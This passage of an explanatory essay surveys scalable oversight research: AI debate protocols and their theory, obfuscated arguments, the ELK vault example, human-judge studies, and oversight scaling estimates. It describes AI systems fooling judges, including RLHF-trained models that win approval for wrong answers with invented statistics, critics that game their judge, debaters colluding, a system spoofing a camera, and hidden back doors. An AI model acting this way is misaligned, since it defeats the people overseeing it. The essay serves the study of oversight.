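A doctor who can't judge the pattern behind a model's advice may still be able to check the advice itself, for instance by testing the new dose in a trial. Similarly, mathematicians had a computer confirm every step of the Riemann proof before anyone fully understood the argument. Such checks can establish that a result is correct without explaining why, and they often take far less work than producing the result.

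### A factor and a shortest route

Suppose someone has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. If she divides by each prime number in turn, she succeeds at the 23rd. If a machine gives her the answer 83 × 97, she can confirm it on paper in a minute. When the number has hundreds of digits, any computer can still multiply the two factors almost instantly, but nobody knows a fast general way for an ordinary computer to find them. She also doesn't need to know how the machine found the factors, since they would be just as correct if it had guessed them.

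Computer scientists call evidence like this a certificate. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates that are easy to check. One such question is whether a delivery van can visit all its customers and return in under 100 km. If a system proposes a 97 km route, the firm only has to add up the distances. If the system also claims that no shorter route exists, the route doesn't prove it, and nobody knows of a short certificate that works for such claims in general.

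Some claims that something doesn't exist are easy to check. For example, the Miller–Rabin test can quickly check that a number has no factors other than 1 and itself, with a negligible chance of error, because mathematicians found a property that distinguishes primes from other numbers. Supervisors rarely have such a shortcut. They can often check that a plan meets a stated target, but it is much harder to check that no better plan exists, or that the plan does no damage they haven't thought of.

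### Two systems and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to extend checking to some of these harder claims. Two AI systems, usually copies of one model and conventionally called Alice and Bob, argue in front of a person:

1. The supervisor puts a question to both systems.
2. Each one commits itself to an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements for their own answer or against the other's.
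4. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

If Alice says that the shortest route is 97 km, Bob can win by producing one of 95 km, and the judge only has to add up distances. If Bob is as good at finding routes as Alice and has an incentive to beat her, his failure to find a shorter one is some evidence that none exists, though that evidence is only as good as his search.

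Irving and colleagues give a less mathematical example, a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees a single line of argument, in which each side has picked the point it expects the other to find hardest to answer, rather than a full comparison of the two places.

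The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, training should make both systems honest, and the developers can then use the answers without holding a debate each time. Whether it is true depends on the judges and the questions, so researchers need to test it experimentally.

In theory, debate can let a judge settle questions far harder than she could answer alone. A single system can help her settle NP questions by giving her certificates, which are short proofs she can check, and each round of replies lets her settle harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, perfect play lets her settle everything in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. One such question is who wins a game of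 Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all such problems.

### Halving a million steps

A judge can settle a dispute about a very long calculation because the debaters can shorten the part she has to check. Suppose a program simulates a power grid one second at a time, and Alice claims to know the state of the grid after 1,048,576 steps, or about twelve days. Checking this by hand at one step a minute would take about two years of nonstop work.

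Instead, Alice states what the grid looks like at the end and at the halfway point. If her final state is wrong, at least one half of the calculation contains an error, and Bob picks one that does. Alice then gives the midpoint of that half, Bob chooses again, and so on. The number of steps in dispute falls to 524,288 after one choice, 1,024 after ten and one after twenty. The engineer looks at the grid before and after that one-second step and applies the simulator's rule. Bob can always steer the debate to a faulty step if Alice lied about the result, and there is no faulty step if she told the truth.

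*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a variant in which the judge may have even less to read. Alice writes out every intermediate value of the computation, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. If the computation consists of 1,048,576 simple logic gates, the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 give the address of the disputed gate and 3 give its output and two inputs. This count excludes the work of writing and searching the rest, and the result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

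Debate works only if the debaters can state each intermediate claim. The halfway state of a simulation is a list of numbers, but it is much less clear what the halfway state of a business plan would be. Randomness is also a problem, because if the simulated wind is random, Alice could pick gusts that are each plausible but together black out the city. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) extends debate to random processes by having both debaters contribute to each random number, so that neither can choose it.

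The judge must also get the last step right, which can be easy even when the whole is very complicated. In a software example, one system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. Their dispute narrows from the whole change to one function, then to one call to a library, and finally to which version of the library is installed, which anyone can look up. Irving and colleagues also imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in which the disputed step uses terms the judge has never met. She might still see that the conclusion follows from the premises. They expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and it is uncertain whether people would judge such steps reliably.

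Finally, when Alice is wrong, Bob has to be able to find out where.

### Errors that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that when people debated physics questions under rules like these, dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither they nor anyone else could find. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

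Factoring is a simple example. Take a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it has factors, so both debaters, Alice and Bob, know this, but neither can find them. Alice still claims that it has none. She argues that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but if Bob could reliably tell which one each time a claim was split like this, he could factor the number. He can't, so he has to guess. If the argument has 1,048,576 steps and a single flaw, he must guess right twenty times in a row to find it, which would happen about once in a million debates.

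The judge can't just side with Bob when he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases, she sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't, and nearly every step she checks is fine. Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would cause much trouble, since judges could learn to distrust arguments of that type. It worried them more that they seemed able to construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. Their method was to pick a claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argue that the claim supports the answer, and repeat. After enough repetitions, a liar's argument rests on several false claims, and the liar needn't know which ones they are.

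The honest arguments were also long, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure about a single step to side with the honest debater. Even that may not be enough, because if an argument needs a hundred steps and each independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 37 percent chance of being right.

Barnes and Christiano trace the problem to the difference between how experts know things and how they can justify them to other people. An expert may be rightly confident because of concepts and experience that a layperson lacks. When she rewrites her reasons as steps that a layperson can judge, the argument becomes very long, and she may lose her sense of where a mistake would be. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about machines. An AI's reasoning may be short enough for another AI to judge, but too long to write out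 in a form that people can judge. So even when people can understand each step of an argument, it may be too long for anyone to follow as a whole.

They concluded that supervisors can rely only on arguments that are short enough for the debaters to search for errors, or robust enough to hold despite a few errors. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument.

### Betting on the weak points

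The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, so that an honest Bob needs only a reasonable amount of computation to go through it. This takes a lot of work. For a large program, Alice would have to document every piece of code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs less computation for some arguments because Bob's job is easier. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate how probable each part is. Alice then picks a part she thinks he has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part. At the end, a person judges a simple claim. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's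 error if she got the direction right and loses points in proportion to it if she got it wrong, and Bob's score is the reverse of hers. She can also win points along the way if his estimate for a claim doesn't fit his estimates for its parts.

Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, only one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which one. Bob rates the whole claim as almost certainly false and each part as 90 percent likely to be true. These ratings are consistent because he only has to believe that one of the ten parts is false. If Alice picks a part, says that 90 percent is too low and the judge rules on it, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. On average she gains nothing, so Bob can deal with the obfuscated argument without finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in general Bob can give probabilities that Alice can't,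 on average, tell from the truth, and that he needs only a limited amount of computation beyond hers.

An honest Alice must give a stable argument, meaning one in which small doubts about the parts can add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. A number ρ measures this. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors in the parts are related. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most published studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. Here ρ is 4, so a 1 percent doubt about each study leaves at most a 4 percent doubt about the claim, whether there are thirty studies or three thousand. For a chain of a hundred steps that are all necessary, ρ is 100. Someone could then have only a 1 percent doubt about each step and still be certain that one of them is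 wrong, which is the situation that obfuscation creates.

The halved simulation is a chain of this kind. Both halves must be right, so ρ is 2 at each of its twenty levels. With d levels, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), which here is 1/2²¹, or about one in two million. The errors in Bob's figures must be small compared with that reward. The theorem's bound on his computation grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so this requirement multiplies the bound by about four trillion. Checking the million steps would take less computation. Prover-estimator debate is therefore better suited to conclusions supported by many separate pieces of evidence than to long proofs or to plans in which everything has to go right.

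An honest Alice must also be able to correctly answer every smaller question her argument raises. If she has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true, which is at least the safer mistake. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain account of the protocol, Beth Barnes said the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had started from. They had wanted to tell sound arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting both. Brown-Cohen and Irving point out that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but they don't know how often that happens or whether human judges can tell that pieces of evidence are independent.

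The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error.

### Has the machine computed more or learned more?

All these results treat a very capable AI as a more powerful computer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is probably the wrong way to measure its advantage. According to a widely held thesis, no physical machine can efficiently solve problems that an ordinary or quantum computer can't. If so, even a superintelligence is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone those in PSPACE. When AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, appears to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about the proteins that occur in nature. On this view, research on scalable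 oversight should start from learning.

Lechner and colleagues also point out that a winning strategy may exist without the debaters ever finding it. In their model, the debaters start without knowing the judge's standards and have to learn them from her verdicts. They construct a case in which opposed debaters, in the worst case, give the wrong answer half the time, while cooperating ones make at most one mistake. The cooperative result is of limited use for oversight because it depends on the debaters sharing the goal of finding the truth, and supervisors hold debates because they can't assume that.

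The result about wrong verdicts is more worrying. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the rate of mistakes eventually falls to about the rate of wrong labels. In debate, each wrong verdict can cause many mistakes. If the best learner would make 10 mistakes with a perfect judge, then 100 wrong verdicts can lead to on the order of 1,000 mistakes. These are worst cases, but they suggest that a judge who is usually right may not be good enough.

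None of this refutes the earlier theorems, which Irving and colleagues had called analogies from the beginning, but the objection affects what there is to check. A model that diagnoses a disease well because it has seen ten million scans may have no chain of steps to divide in half. Barnes and Christiano had made a similar distinction between what a system knows by reasoning and what it knows by generalising from data, and debate mainly verifies the first. Supervisors can check the second by testing the model on scans with known diagnoses, which gives good evidence as long as new patients resemble the old ones.

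### What the judge still has to understand

The engineer can judge one second of the simulation while ignoring the other 1,048,575, but she needs to understand the specification, which is the statement of what she wanted to know. As with a proof about her simulator, a correct verdict can't reveal an error in the simulator. She also won't learn about an overload on the fifth day if she asks only about the state of the grid after twelve days.

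The judge has to understand a step well enough to notice when she can't judge it. One risk is that debaters learn where judges go wrong. Charlie Steiner, a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's account, asked what would happen if people always found gloomy claims improbable. Alice could exploit this, because she both writes the parts of her argument and chooses which one to pursue. Irving agreed that it was a big issue and was particularly concerned about using such methods to judge AI-written safety research, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

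Somebody also has to understand why the procedure deserves trust. Bob's failure to find an error is evidence only if he is about as capable as Alice, knows what she knows and gains by exposing her. Irving says that if Alice were a much stronger or very different model, she could steer the argument to where Bob couldn't defend against her. If both systems had learned to help each other deceive the judge, Bob's silence would be worthless as evidence. An engineer can reasonably leave these questions to specialists, but the answers depend on how developers trained the two systems and can't be found by reading the debate. With a proof in Lean, the corresponding question is whether a small program applies fixed rules correctly, which is much easier to answer.

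A debate can harm the judge even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can often win with any of several true arguments, and can choose the one that also serves another purpose. The engineer might get the right answer about tonight's switch but come away with a slanted view of whether the city should buy more AI systems. In their mathematical model of one protocol, a debater slightly biases its estimates to convey information about an unrelated question. A small bias hardly changes its chance of winning, but the information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues reduce this by testing for bias that persists over several rounds, but this limits only the kind of influence they studied.

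### When the outcome only looks right

Some supervisors might check results instead of judging arguments. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why that can fail. In its example, a vault protects a diamond with robot arms, trapdoors and other devices. An AI system operates them in sequences too complicated for people to follow, so the owners check a camera to see whether the diamond is still there. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the check passes even though the diamond is gone. More cameras would make this harder, but a capable enough thief, or the system itself, could still fool the owners.

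The system may represent internally that someone has tampered with the camera, since predicting what the camera will show requires this information. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train the system to report such things. The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a component that answers questions, and reward it for correct answers to questions people can already answer. This training would reward two very different reporters equally. In the terms that *Evaluation-Conditioned Training (2026)* restates, a direct translator reports what the system represents, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, and in those cases nobody can supply the correct answer for training.

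Having experts stage more elaborate thefts doesn't remove the difficulty, because the reporter can learn to simulate the experts. Developers could penalise complicated reporters, since simulating a person is presumably complicated. But if the system's model of the vault is even more complicated, translating it could be harder than simulating a person, and the penalty would favour a reporter that simulates the experts. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. If nothing in the system's model corresponds neatly to "diamond", it isn't clear what a correct translation would be. The tools that turn a model's activations into English face the same problem.

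*ARC's Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a more modest aim, which is to tell whether the model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault or only that it will appear to stay. Researchers might do this by comparing what happens inside the model with what happens there in ordinary cases they trust. This is promising for a vault, which works normally on most nights. With a new cancer drug, there are no earlier cures to compare against, though researchers could still ask whether the patient looks healthy for the usual reasons.

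*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes another approach, in which developers train a model under evaluators of varying quality and then ask it to act as if an ideal evaluator were watching. The model might extrapolate from better evaluators to the truth, or to whatever would impress a very careful person. Nobody has an ideal evaluator to check which it did.

### Nothing to check against

Everyone agrees that the diamond should be in the vault, but a government that asks for the best education policy has no such clear specification. It could specify higher test scores in five years, but a system might achieve those by having schools drop music or turn away weak pupils. Debate can help, since a judge can compare two policies without a formula for what makes one better, and a debater can point out what happens to the weak pupils. But Irving and colleagues accept that their theory may not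 apply where people can't formalise their standards. Debaters can narrow a dispute about enrolment figures to one number, but they may never reduce a dispute about how to weigh fairness against average results to a small step that a judge could settle.

Other actions have a clear specification, but nobody can check in time whether they meet it. For example, a trial could show whether an ageing treatment causes cancer after thirty years, but the result would come thirty years too late. Irving and colleagues compare such cases to debating whether a hidden coin landed heads. The debaters can still argue about animal studies and similar drugs, but the judge will be assessing the quality of a prediction.

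The absence of hidden harm is hard to check for the same reason as the absence of a shorter route. If a system writes a million lines of software and claims that they contain no back door (a secret way in), finding one would refute the claim, but in general no certificate would confirm it. A reviewer's failure to find a back door is weak evidence if the system could hide one from a copy of itself. Under prover-estimator debate, Bob could express his doubt as a low probability, but the supervisors would then probably reject much harmless software too. Supervisors can make the question easier by narrowing it. For example, a proof checker might confirm that the program never sends data to an address outside an approved list, but this would not rule out harms that nobody thought to specify.

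For questions like these, Irving and colleagues suggest that judges should reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that the admission is justified. Alice might argue that no evidence available today could settle what the treatment does after thirty years, and Bob would have to produce such evidence to beat her. If debaters plead ignorance too often, supervisors will notice, because the debates will be useless. They may not notice when Alice should have admitted ignorance but Bob was unable to show that she should have.

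## How well do people judge systems stronger than they are?

Debate works only if the judge usually gets the last step right, and researchers need experiments to find out whether people do. These experiments are awkward to design because researchers need to know the right answers to score the judges, but a question that people can already answer isn't beyond them. Most researchers therefore handicap the judge by hiding a text from her, giving her only a few minutes, or replacing her with a weaker AI model. They then compare the verdicts with the known answers.

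### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story and saw only their arguments, which totaled at most 900 words. A program marked the quotations that really came from the story. For comparison, judges also answered with no help, or after questioning a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Twenty-one people made 953 judgments in the final test, and AI models did the same task.

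| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Guessing between two answers would score 50 percent. In an earlier study, people who could read the story got 89 percent of such questions right, so debate seems to have made up for most of what the judges lost by not reading it. Khan and colleagues also chose the most persuasive of several possible arguments. When the judges were models, this raised accuracy in debates but lowered it with a single adviser.

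Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested how much of debate's benefit depends on hiding information from the judge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used only model judges, on nine tasks with 128 questions each. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate again helped most judges, though even a weak judge did better when it was given the article instead. When nothing was hidden, as in the mathematics, logic and general knowledge tasks, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Much of the gain in the first experiment may therefore have come from the quotations.

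Debate still had one advantage over a lone adviser. When the adviser could choose which answer to defend, judges believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, though they also rejected more right ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps if everything is visible. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's score in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the objection without checking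 it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. It is plausible that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right from wrong and the judge checks the critic's objections. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule, but developers can test for both conditions before they rely on a debate.

### Newer trials with human judges

In one of the newest human studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers didn't hide a text from these judges. They balanced the groups so that about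 half of the people started with a false belief about the subject in general.

Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after). The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, so debate corrected more people than it misled. But that group started out less accurate than random guessing, and the percentages imply that it had only 92 people and the adviser group only 80. With groups this small, the final nine-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

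Combining several people's verdicts helped more than discussing them. When Carro and colleagues combined verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. When people discussed the question after reading the debate, accuracy hardly changed. Across the single-judge and discussion groups, verdicts held with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all verdicts.

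*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people judged AI-written debates about four detective stories without reading the stories. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding, needless jargon or a logical fallacy. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only 30 percent of participants could say afterwards which side had used the trick.

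In this experiment, the honest side had less chance to respond than debate is supposed to give it. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches to include the trick but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent could not point it out. They also used only tricks that had changed at least one AI model's verdict in a preliminary test. The result therefore shows that people are susceptible to such tricks, but not how well a capable opponent could protect them.

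Liu and colleagues also found that people were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. I would not read much into that difference, because each story had a fixed speaking order. The side accusing the culprit went first in two stories and second in the other two, and the stories where it went second may have been harder.

### When training rewards approval

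Developers also use human judgments to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely, which gives the model an incentive to exploit the judges' weaknesses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this training affects people's judgments. They trained small models on automatic stand-ins for human approval. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer about a long passage, and 10 programming students had ten minutes to check each program.

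Training the model made people approve its outputs more often but hardly made the outputs more correct. Readers accepted 41.0 percent of wrong answers before the training and 65.1 percent after it. Programmers' acceptance of wrong programs rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. In one version of the reading task, the readers' overall error rate reached 58.5 percent, which is worse than random guessing. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so they weren't making less effort.

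The programmers mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test. After training, wrong programs could pass all of them, including one that passed only 27 percent of the official tests. The trained model's code also had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, which made it harder to read and left people even more dependent on testing. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the problem seems to come from rewarding what looks right.

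Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics, using a weaker judge model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the judge accepted more and more wrong solutions as training went on. Adding a critic, also trained on the judge's verdicts, kept the judge accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with a critic, 72.6 percent without one, and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the fairly small gap between the last two figures.

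The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer fixed this but left less room for a careful objection. All the judges were models, so nobody knows whether the same limit would protect human judges.

### Learning from a worse teacher

Perhaps supervisors don't have to judge hard cases well if a strong model can work out what they meant. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this by training strong models on the answers of weak ones, mistakes included. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

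(student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (score after training on true answers − weak teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student scores 75 percent, and the same student would score 90 percent after training on true answers, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. Adding a training term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's, raised this to nearly 80 percent. Results were worse in chess puzzles, where the share recovered fell as the student got stronger, and in predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, where it was only about 10 percent.

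The student can do better than its teacher because it has already learned much about the task and mainly has to learn which task is intended. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this account, in which the weak teacher's labels draw out features the strong student learned earlier. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists rival explanations, such as that the student has greater capacity or that its training stops before it learns the teacher's errors, and considers whether the student needs any such advantage.

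It is difficult to know when to stop training the student without the true answers. Burns and colleagues found that when the gap between student and teacher was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell as it began to copy the teacher's mistakes. This resembles the reporter in the diamond example that learns to say what a person would conclude. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to identify which of the teacher's labels to trust. It reports that earlier methods still left students behind models trained on true answers, and that confidently wrong labels do much more harm when new cases differ from the training data. A superintelligence would presumably meet many cases unlike its training data.

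### How quickly does oversight fail?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how the chance of success falls as the gap grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, and gave each model a separate rating for each role. As in chess, the difference between two ratings gives the overseer's chance of winning:

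p = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 Elo points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. But a model's rating in a game doesn't necessarily rise at the same rate as its general ability. When one model hid a back door in a program and another inspected the program, general ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. In debate, general ability helped judges but didn't make debaters more successful at misleading them.

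Engels and colleagues then considered oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Suppose a model's rating in an oversight game rises one point for each point of general ability, and the final system is 400 points above the first overseer. If neither role has an advantage, a single check succeeds 9 percent of the time, while two checks across 200-point gaps both succeed only 6 percent of the time. If the overseer's role carries a 400-point advantage, one check succeeds 50 percent of the time, two both succeed 58 percent of the time, and three all succeed 56 percent of the time. Adding stages therefore helps only when the game already favours the overseer, and adding too many lowers the chance of success again.

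At a general gap of 400 points, the measured ratings gave an estimated chance of success of 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden killer), 10.0 percent for back doors and 9.4 percent for a role-played escape attempt. The chances fall further for stronger systems. Even the debate figure is discouraging, since a judge picking between two answers at random is right half the time. These numbers shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because they come from 2025 models, the role-played escape is weak evidence about a real one, and the back doors were often obvious to people.

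The calculation also treats each check as a separate chance to catch a problem, which may be too optimistic if the models make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that models' mistakes have become more alike as the models have become more capable. Carro and colleagues found a related problem in panels of AI judges. When all the judges were copies of one model, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority corrected theirs. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven didn't reliably help.

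### Can the stronger system explain itself?

Developers could instead train the stronger system to make its work easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model could check. They also trained it to write wrong solutions that would fool the smaller model, while the smaller model learned to catch them. After this training, people working under a time limit also found the honest solutions easier to check. The model solved fewer problems than one trained only to be right, but its solutions were easier to follow. Elasky and colleagues point out that the method trains for readable reasoning and not directly for true conclusions.

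A more ambitious hope is that AI will teach its supervisors. Been Kim and colleagues (2025) propose "agentic interpretability", in which a model converses with a person, works out what she understands, and adapts its explanations to help her understand the model better. This might also help people learn concepts that only machines have so far. But Kim and colleagues accept that the approach is less suitable when the stakes are high and the model may be deceptive, because it depends on the model's cooperation.

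Some evidence suggests that people can learn from an unreliable machine. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who could chat with an error-prone assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or people alone, so they must have rejected at least some of its mistakes. But people can also reject judgments they should accept. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a study with 373 participants, found that people mistakenly distrusted the machine when it was confident.

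A model that can predict what will convince a listener can teach her or mislead her, and she may feel equally well informed either way. After training, Wen and colleagues' model defended wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. One reader who was shown made-up figures agreed that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". A simplified explanation can mislead a listener without saying anything false, by leaving out the fact that would have changed her mind.

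To tell teaching from persuasion, researchers can ask people about something the explanation didn't cover. Schut and colleagues did this by having their grandmasters solve new puzzles after studying AlphaZero's moves. In one experiment, Carro and colleagues asked people about a related point that the debate hadn't discussed. These people chose correctly 58.4 percent of the time, about as often as people who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. It might, but the result isn't statistically distinguishable from guessing, and people with a correct general belief could get many of these questions right without much understanding.

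### How close are these gaps to the real one?

Hiding a story from a judge makes it opaque to her rather than incomprehensible, because she could answer the question if she could read the story. Judges with short deadlines are closer to the grid engineer's position, but the readers and programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could presumably have found many of the errors with another hour.

A weak model judging a stronger one faces a gap in ability that access alone can't close. Burns and colleagues give two reasons this gap may still be easier to close than the one between people and a superintelligence. First, their strong models had learned from human writing, which already contained good answers to the test questions, whereas superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out. Second, a future system will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it could learn to imitate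 its supervisors' errors more easily than GPT-4 learned to imitate GPT-2's.

The failures in these experiments are probably better evidence about superintelligence than the successes. If training can teach a small model to convince people of wrong answers to questions they could have settled with more time, a far more capable model should find it easier. A judge's success with 900 words about a short story is much weaker evidence that she could judge a plan built on concepts that are new to her. But the failures may overstate the difficulty of oversight, because real supervisors could have more training, time and tools than volunteers in an online study.

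Researchers could test human judgment across a real gap in ability by using games where machines already beat every human and the correct answer can be checked independently. For example, a grandmaster could judge between two chess engines arguing for different moves in a seven-piece endgame, and researchers could check the verdict against a tablebase of solved endgames.

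## Will volume defeat human oversight before difficulty does?

The judges in those experiments considered one question at a time, but an engineer at an AI company has a queue of work to review that grows while she reads. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that this volume is a more urgent problem than difficulty. Research on scalable oversight has mostly prepared for machine output that experts can't understand. Bodkin and colleagues expect the amount of output to overwhelm people long before the output becomes too difficult, because nobody will have had time to read work that a competent colleague could easily have followed.

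### Who still reads the code?

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. OpenAI and Google report shares of at least 75 percent. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that line counts almost certainly overstate the productivity gain, but reviewers still have to read all of those lines.

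AI is also taking over more of the research. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person could do all three without understanding the work. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how well people oversee AI agents, but Bodkin and colleagues found no measure from Anthropic or OpenAI of what the staff understand.

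Some staff have described the change themselves. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that human researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research done by models, and that he barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that people there had "really no choice" but to have one copy of GPT-6 Astra read another's output. He thought people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". These are a few people's remarks, so they don't show how common the experience is.

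### Fewer comments per line

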